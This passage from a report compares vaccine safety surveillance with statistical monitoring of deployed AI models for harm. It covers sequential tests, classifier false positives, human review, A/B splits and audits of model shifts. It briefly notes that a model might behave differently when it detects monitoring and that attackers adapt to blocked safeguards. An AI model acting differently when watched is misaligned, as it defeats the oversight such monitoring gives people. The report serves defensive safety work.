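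People's behavior can also change in response to what monitoring finds. News about a vaccine may increase the number of reports, but it does not change how often the vaccine causes a seizure. By contrast, more people may try to bypass a model's safeguards after hearing of a way to do it, and attackers can switch to a new method once the developer blocks the old one. During the GPT-4o episode, some users deliberately provoked bad responses to post online, so publicity probably increased both bad responses and complaints. Rao and colleagues add that a model might behave differently when it detects monitoring, which a medicine can't do.

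### Responding to a signal

When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they may stop the drug to see whether the patient recovers, and occasionally give it again to see whether the reaction returns. Balendran and colleagues compare this with reproducing an AI system's error and then removing parts of the system one at a time to find the cause. People investigating an AI model have a large advantage, because they can repeat a request a thousand times without putting a patient at risk. Repetition can show that the model gives a harmful answer, but not that the answer injured the person who reported it.

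Developers can also act sooner. OpenAI withdrew its update within about a week, while RotaShield was on the market for more than ten months before CDC recommended a pause. Returning to an earlier version is easy to reverse and users often lose little, so a developer can reasonably do it on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to suspend a vaccine. It doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, and it doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

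Detecting harm quickly matters more for AI because a faulty update can reach every user at once. Vaccinating a population takes months or years, so the MMRV signal came early enough to protect many children who had not yet had their first dose. A developer can recreate this delay by giving a new version to a small share of users first. If it chooses them at random, the other users can serve as a comparison group. But a trial release of a few days will miss any harm that takes longer to appear.

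*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before release, with baseline performance, alert thresholds, the people responsible and the conditions for withdrawing a version. Such a plan would settle what to do once a test finds an anomaly, a question that participants raised at NIST's workshops. A company would also find it harder to raise an alert threshold after seeing an inconvenient result.

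### Who should do the monitoring?

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked how to monitor the performance of AI medical devices in ordinary use and received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, hospitals and surgeons said that manufacturers should do the monitoring, partly because many rural hospitals lack the staff. Manufacturers said that existing quality rules were enough and that new ones could harm safety and innovation. Patients asked for more openness, and one patient advocate noted that the usual measures rarely include burdens such as extra appointments and distress.

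*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who would watch for changes in the model, and hospitals, which would check whether it is safe in clinical use. This makes sense because each can see something the other can't, but the paper acknowledges that their data are often stored in separate systems.

Developers are best placed in practice to monitor their own models, since they have the data and can fix faults. But Dai and colleagues warn that a developer may define the problem too narrowly, ignore what it finds or keep the results private. Stein and Dunlop (2024) therefore argue in *Safe beyond sale* that governments need better information about how people use AI.

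A regulator would be more independent but might lack the money or expertise. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, about half the annual value of Sentinel's current contract. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a reporting system could start small and would not need a new agency. That seems right for collecting reports, but analyzing the logs of several large developers would take many more specialists.

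Another option is an independent network. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, plans to add monitoring results to its national registry of medical models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Hospitals would share their results on agreed measures. The coalition has also recommended a national network of laboratories to test models before and after release. Such networks depend on stable funding and on members' willingness to share. Dai and colleagues note that many outside audits rely on foundations and that some projects have disappeared.

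### A Sentinel for AI

Sentinel's distributed design could combine some strengths of these options. Each developer would keep its own logs, using shared codes for model versions, uses and types of harm. An independent operator would receive only counts. It could then add up counts of a rare harm across several companies, or check whether a fault at one company also appeared at others. Price has argued for a related method, federated learning, which would let health systems learn from one another's patient data.

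The biggest weakness is that developers have a stake in the results. An insurer has little reason to hide the side effects of another company's drug, but a developer that reports harm from its own model may lose customers or face lawsuits. The operator would need to check the developers' counts, which it could do by using its own classifier, reading a random sample of conversations, or sending the models test conversations to see whether they appeared in the results. Legal protection for honest reporting would reduce the temptation to hide problems, but might also make it harder for injured users to win compensation.

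Privacy is a serious objection to pooling the data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal information that companies can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. A system that returned only counts would avoid much of this problem. However, very small counts can still identify people, and letting outsiders read sample conversations would strengthen checks on developers but expose users' private material.

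Someone would also have to pay for the monitoring. Price writes that insurers rarely reimburse hospitals for monitoring AI, and suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, could require hospitals to share performance data as a condition of being paid for using AI. Chatbots have no equivalent payer, but a government could charge developers a fee, as the FDA does with drug companies to cover part of Sentinel's cost.

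Finally, companies may say that their usage and failure rates are trade secrets. Price considers it "deeply unhelpful" to treat information about medical AI's performance as property, because hospitals need that information to improve care. The US Constitution limits the government's power to take trade secrets without compensation, but Price argues that regulators can require future disclosure as a condition of approval or funding. That could work for AI medical devices, but general-purpose chatbots do not need FDA approval, so lawmakers would probably have to create a separate duty to share the data.

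## How would these methods perform on AI traffic?

If a developer could count every serious failure correctly, the VSD's sequential test would usually detect a doubling in the rate of even a very rare failure within days. In practice, a classifier would do most of the counting, and its mistakes could outnumber the real failures by hundreds to one. The test would then respond mainly to changes in the classifier's error rate.

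### An invented case

In this invented example, a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and its developer monitors one kind of failure, recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The old version failed this way twice a day on average. The developer releases a new version, and we assume for now that it can find and confirm every failure immediately. Testing before release would have helped little, because at the old version's failure rate, 3,000 test conversations would have had a 0.6% chance of containing even one such failure.

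The developer uses MaxSPRT to compare the number of failures with the number expected from the old version's failure rate. Monitoring stops when the expected number reaches a limit, *T*, so *T* = 20 corresponds to 10 days. Kulldorff and Silva give exact results for a 5% false-alarm probability, which convert to days as follows. The average times include only the occasions when the test signals.

| True failure rate | *T* | Length of monitoring | Power | Average time to a signal |
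|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 20 | 10 days | 45% | 4.3 days |
| 1.5 times | 50 | 25 days | 80% | 10 days |
| 1.5 times | 100 | 50 days | 98% | 15 days |
| Twice | 20 | 10 days | 92% | 3.5 days |
| Twice | 100 | 50 days | Nearly 100% | 4.7 days |
| Ten times | 20 | 10 days | Nearly 100% | 3.4 hours |

With *T* = 20, a doubled failure rate would have caused about seven extra failures by the time of an average signal. With *T* = 100, a 50% increase would have caused about 15.

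These results assume that the developer knows the old rate precisely. Silva and Maro advise having at least five times as much historical data. With *T* = 20, that would mean 50 days of data from the old version, which may not have been in use that long.

The results also assume that failures are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier responses and each conversation builds on its own history. For example, a user might repeat a successful request or post it online for others to copy.

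Clustering of this kind raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer tests once, after 10 days, and raises an alarm if it sees 29 or more failures when 20 are expected. If failures are independent, the probability of a false alarm is 3.4%. If the same average number of failures arrives in pairs, it is 8%, and if they arrive in groups of five, it is 21%. Counting affected users instead of conversations would remove repeats by one person but not copying between users.

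Frequent releases add false alarms. A developer who starts a new 10-day test after each release would run about 36 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would get nearly two false alarms a year for this outcome alone, and about 36 for 20 outcomes.

### When a classifier does the counting

Nobody can read a million conversations a day, so suppose the developer uses a classifier that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.

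| Situation | Real failures per day | True flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| Failure rate doubles | 4 | 3.6 | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.11% | 2 | 1.8 | 1,100 | 1,102 |
| Failures rise sixfold, false-positive rate falls to 0.099% | 12 | 10.8 | 990 | 1,001 |

About 1,000 of the 1,002 daily flags are false. If the failure rate doubled, the daily total would rise by only about two, while chance alone typically moves it by about 32. Even a single test at the end of the monitoring period would need more than seven years of data to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

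A tiny change in the classifier's errors has a much larger effect. The false-positive rate might rise from 0.1% to 0.11% because pharmacology students are preparing for exams, or because the new version mentions doses more often in harmless answers. This would add 100 flags a day. After one day, MaxSPRT's log likelihood ratio would be about 4.8, above the limit of 4.32 for *T* = 1,000, so the developer would get a signal even though the model was no more harmful than before. A stricter limit would only delay the signal, because the ratio would grow by about another 4.8 each day.

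Real failures would have to rise from 2 a day to about 113 to add as many flags. A slight improvement in the classifier could also hide a serious problem. In the last row of the table, failures rise sixfold but the total number of flags falls.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty in measuring signs of psychosis and suicidal planning. The company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, and it accepts some false positives in order to detect a useful share of these conversations. In the invented case, the false-positive rate would have to be more than 500 times lower for even half the flags to be true.

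The same classifier would work much better for a common failure. If one conversation in 1,000 went wrong, the classifier would produce about 1,900 flags a day, and 900 of them would be correct. If the failure rate doubled, the total would rise to about 2,800 a day, and MaxSPRT would probably signal within an hour.

### Reading the flags

One remedy is to have people check the flags, and then to run the test only on the failures they confirm. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, reading the 1,002 conversations flagged each day would take about 84 hours, which is full-time work for 15 people. They would find one real failure for every 46 hours of reading. MaxSPRT would then detect a doubled failure rate in an average of 3.9 days, almost as quickly as if the developer knew about every failure.

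Reading a random tenth of the flags would take one or two people, but they would confirm only one failure every five or six days, and the average time to detect a doubled rate would rise to 39 days. Making the classifier stricter could reduce the workload with less delay. Suppose a higher threshold reduced the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the share of failures caught to 60%. Reviewers would read about 101 flags a day, nearly the same number as in the random tenth, but would detect a doubled rate in about 5.8 days.

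Random samples are more useful for investigating an alarm. Suppose the daily number of flags jumps by 100 and reviewers read a random sample of 200 flags, which takes about 17 hours. The sample would contain about 18 real failures if the extra flags were real, and usually none if the classifier had drifted.

Reading flagged conversations can't reveal failures the classifier misses. If the new version fails twice as often, but in a way that halves the classifier's detection rate, the number of confirmed failures will stay the same. Random checks of unflagged conversations are unlikely to help much, because only about one in 450,000 would contain a missed failure. A team that read 1,000 a day would find one about every 15 months.

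Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed one in 100 false flags, they would record about 10 false failures a day alongside 1.8 real ones, and if the real failures doubled, the recorded total would rise by only 15%. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so the real error rate is probably higher than 1%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test that needs fewer human labels (judgments of whether an output is wrong). A second model labels many outputs, people label a few, and the developer uses the outputs with both labels to correct the second model's bias. Suppose the second model judges 8% of a large sample to be wrong. On a smaller sample, people judge 12% wrong and the second model 9%. The corrected estimate for the large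 sample is 8% + (12% − 9%), or 11%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. Each step had one output with a human label and 15 without. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The test signaled at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a test that used only the human labels. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. With a stronger labeling model, the test signaled at about step 450.

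The method saves some labeling when errors are common, but it would not help much in the invented case. People would have to label about 500,000 randomly chosen conversations to see one failure, so they would rarely have a failure to compare with the model's labels.

### Comparing two versions at once

Another remedy is to randomly assign half of the users to the old version and half to the new one. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as exam season or a new classifier, then cancels out. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.11% in both groups, each would have about 551 flags a day and the binomial version of MaxSPRT would usually not signal.

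Detecting a real increase takes longer. If every failure were counted, the developer would see one a day from the old version and two a day from a new version with twice the failure rate. Silva and Maro's simulations suggest that the test would need about 53 failures in total, which would take 18 days, versus 3.5 days if the developer compared all traffic with a known historical rate. By then the new version would have caused about 18 extra failures, versus seven with the historical comparison. If only 5% of users received the new version, detection would take roughly three months.

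A random split also can't correct an error that depends on the version. If the new version's style raised its false-positive rate to 0.11%, it would get about 50 more flags a day than the old version, and the test would probably produce a false signal within four days. The split wouldn't reveal a harm that both versions cause equally, or make two extra failures visible among 1,000 false flags.

An outside auditor can send the same prompts to two versions of a model, but usually can't assign a company's users to different versions. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for comparing the two versions' responses. A program scores each response, for instance for toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the two versions' scores differ, and it signals a difference when the winnings pass a preset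 limit, as in the e-value methods. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and compared the altered versions with the originals. The test often needed only hundreds of prompts, and with up to 2,000 it detected almost 80% of the smallest changes. When both sets of responses came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. The test works well for broad changes in behavior, but 2,000 ordinary prompts would almost never produce a failure that occurs twice in a million conversations.

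Auditors can also look for any change in a model, harmful or not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next words. They made more than half a million comparisons, so an ordinary 5% threshold would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms. They instead set the threshold at 12 standard deviations above the recent average and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers said they could not share details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real.

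### Negative controls and planted failures

Negative controls can help a developer judge whether a rise in flags is unusual. For a chatbot, these might be flags that the update should not affect, such as flags for copyright violations. Suppose they show that flag counts typically drift by about 10% for reasons unrelated to harm. Without calibration, a 10% rise after one day has a one-sided p-value of about 0.001. Empirical calibration, which allows for this drift, raises the p-value to about 0.18, so there is no signal.

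Calibration reduces sensitivity. Even unlimited data would not produce a signal unless flags rose by about 18%, which would require real failures to increase from 2 a day to about 200. The controls would also have to share the classifier's bias. Copyright flags, for example, would not reveal a drift that affects only conversations about medicines.

AI developers can measure how many failures they miss more easily than vaccine researchers can. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* did not use real vaccine harms as positive controls, because well-established harms are rare, their exact size is unknown, and doctors try to prevent them. An AI developer can write 1,000 conversations that contain a known failure, mix them with ordinary traffic, and measure a classifier's detection rate to within about two percentage points. But this would not show how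 well the classifier detects failures that nobody has thought to write.

### Few failures and late changes

When counts are small, it helps to require a minimum number of failures before the test can signal. With *T* = 20 and perfect counting, a minimum of six failures would reduce the average time to detect a doubled failure rate from 3.5 days to 3.3 days. The same minimum would make no difference to a test on the classifier's flags, because the first six flags would arrive in about nine minutes.

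MaxSPRT also works less well when a problem begins partway through monitoring. Suppose the developer plans to monitor for 100 days and the failure rate doubles after day 50. By then there have been about 100 failures, as expected, and including this normal period in the count dilutes the later increase. If the counts followed their averages exactly, the test would signal about 17 days after the change. If the rate had doubled at the start, the test would signal after about five days on average. Late changes are likely for AI models, since attackers can discover a new way around a model's safeguards at any time.

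Xie therefore recommends change-point detection, which looks for a recent departure from normal behavior. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To detect a doubled failure rate, the developer keeps a running total, adding ln 2, or 0.69, for each failure and subtracting 1 for each expected failure, but never letting the total fall below zero. This floor keeps a long normal period from building up a negative total that would delay the alarm. If the developer sets the alarm at a total of 5, a doubled rate takes five or six days to detect on average, whenever it begins. But a CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, in this case about once a year.

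*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned version of CUSUM to single responses. It tries to detect when a model starts making things up, while the model is still writing. At the same false-alarm rate, the method took an average of 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect a hallucination, compared with 31 for a simpler detector. These averages exclude missed hallucinations.

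### A test built on users' reports

Developers could also test voluntary reports sequentially. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether any group makes up a much larger share of the reports about a system than of its users. For example, if a group makes up 8% of users, the test might look for evidence that it accounts for more than 16% of reports. Each group is tested separately, with stricter thresholds when there are more groups.

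One version of the test uses the same kind of betting as e-values. A gambler might start with $1 and see it multiplied by 1.42 after each report from the group and by 0.92 after every other report. This is a fair bet if the group accounts for exactly 16% of reports. With 29 groups and a total false-alarm probability of 10%, the test signals when the money reaches $290. In practice, the bet sizes are adjusted as reports arrive.

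This approach requires knowing each group's share of users, which FAERS and VAERS do not record. It also requires an assumption about how readily people report. Suppose a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per real harm as the average user. The group's risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex. They tried each of three statistical methods with three thresholds, requiring a group's share of reports to be more than 2, 2.5 or 3 times its share of vaccinated people. All nine analyses flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. Those flags would have come between February 22 and April 20, 2021, before health authorities recognized the link in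 June. The betting method needed 61 to 80 reports. The method that flagged the group after 34 reports controls false alarms only approximately when there are few reports.

The researchers knew in advance that myocarditis was the right outcome to test. They suggest that published cases in early 2021 could have prompted someone to look for it. Without such a clue, an analyst might have had to test 10,000 outcomes in each of the 29 groups. The betting threshold would rise from $290 to $2.9 million, but because the money grows exponentially, the number of reports needed would rise only from 61 to roughly 160. A bigger problem is that many outcomes would produce signals simply because different groups have different illnesses. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without a vaccine, and the test does not adjust for background rates.

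In a second example, the researchers simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large lenders had rejected, to find groups in which applicants with healthy finances were rejected unusually often. They used the betting method to flag groups whose share of complaints was at least 1.2 times the expected share. It flagged a group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, and the flagged groups faced about 1.7 times the average risk.

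But one of the faster methods made a serious error when applicants in poor financial health were more likely to complain. With a threshold of 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times that of all applicants. A similar problem could arise with chatbots if the people who complain most are not those harmed most often. Developers also often don't know users' ages, but they could group reports by language or model version, which are easier to identify.

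### Alarms in practice

The mathematical guarantees of these tests depend on assumptions that real data may not meet. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a sequential monitor to software that continuously corrects forecasts of electricity use, road traffic, weather and other data. With a 5% false-alarm probability, they would have expected at most about 7 false alarms in 135 runs on data they had not corrupted, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135.

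Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data. But when Han and Qu created data with no drift, the monitor still raised an alarm in all 60 runs. On independent random scores, the same test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The problem was therefore in the scores it received, which were not independent because successive forecasts overlapped and the software kept changing as it learned.

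The automatic response to the alarms then made the forecasts worse, increasing one model's error about twelvefold during an unusual period in the weather data. AI developers face a similar risk if an alarm automatically changes a model. Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor on problem-free data before trusting its stated false-alarm rate. A chatbot developer could do this by randomly dividing users of the same version into two groups and counting how often the monitor finds a difference.

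Sometimes a simple threshold works almost as well as a sequential test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for stopping a single response or conversation when it becomes unsafe. One method stops the text when a classifier's safety score falls below a threshold set from earlier examples. The others use a sequential test to build up evidence.

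On mathematics problems, the simple threshold caught wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than the sequential tests, but the sequential tests sometimes caught more wrong answers. One sequential test exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate when that rate was set to 5% and 10%. The quality of the classifier mattered more than the choice of method. The simple threshold caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset when it used a classifier trained for the task, but no method caught more than 80% of the harmful conversations in another dataset with a general-purpose classifier.

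Such monitors limit the share of safe conversations they interrupt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they would interrupt about 50,000 safe conversations a day in the hypothetical example.

### Do developers use these tests?

No major AI developer is publicly known to monitor harm in live traffic with a sequential test that controls the total false-alarm probability. Developers may do so privately, and some already have much of what they would need. OpenAI bought Statsig, whose platform supports A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* states that the platform had already played a central role in how OpenAI released products. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation* describes a team that builds systems for experiments and gradual releases.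 OpenAI could use such systems to compare harm between versions, but neither document mentions a sequential test for this purpose.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that user complaints remain important. Users said its coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users described very different symptoms. A test on all traffic can easily miss this kind of fault, just as totals for all ages obscured the myocarditis risk in young men. Testing each part separately would make an increase in failures clearer but would require more tests, with fewer failures in each test.

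Hospitals have published more about their monitoring routines. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care. Each AI system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the results change and what they should do. The researchers warn that hospitals with fewer resources may struggle with the effort and cost. Software is becoming less of an obstacle, since a page in glide-py's free documentation, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, explains how to run Zhang and colleagues' test on successive batches of live data. Users still have to supply reliable labels and choose the alarm threshold.
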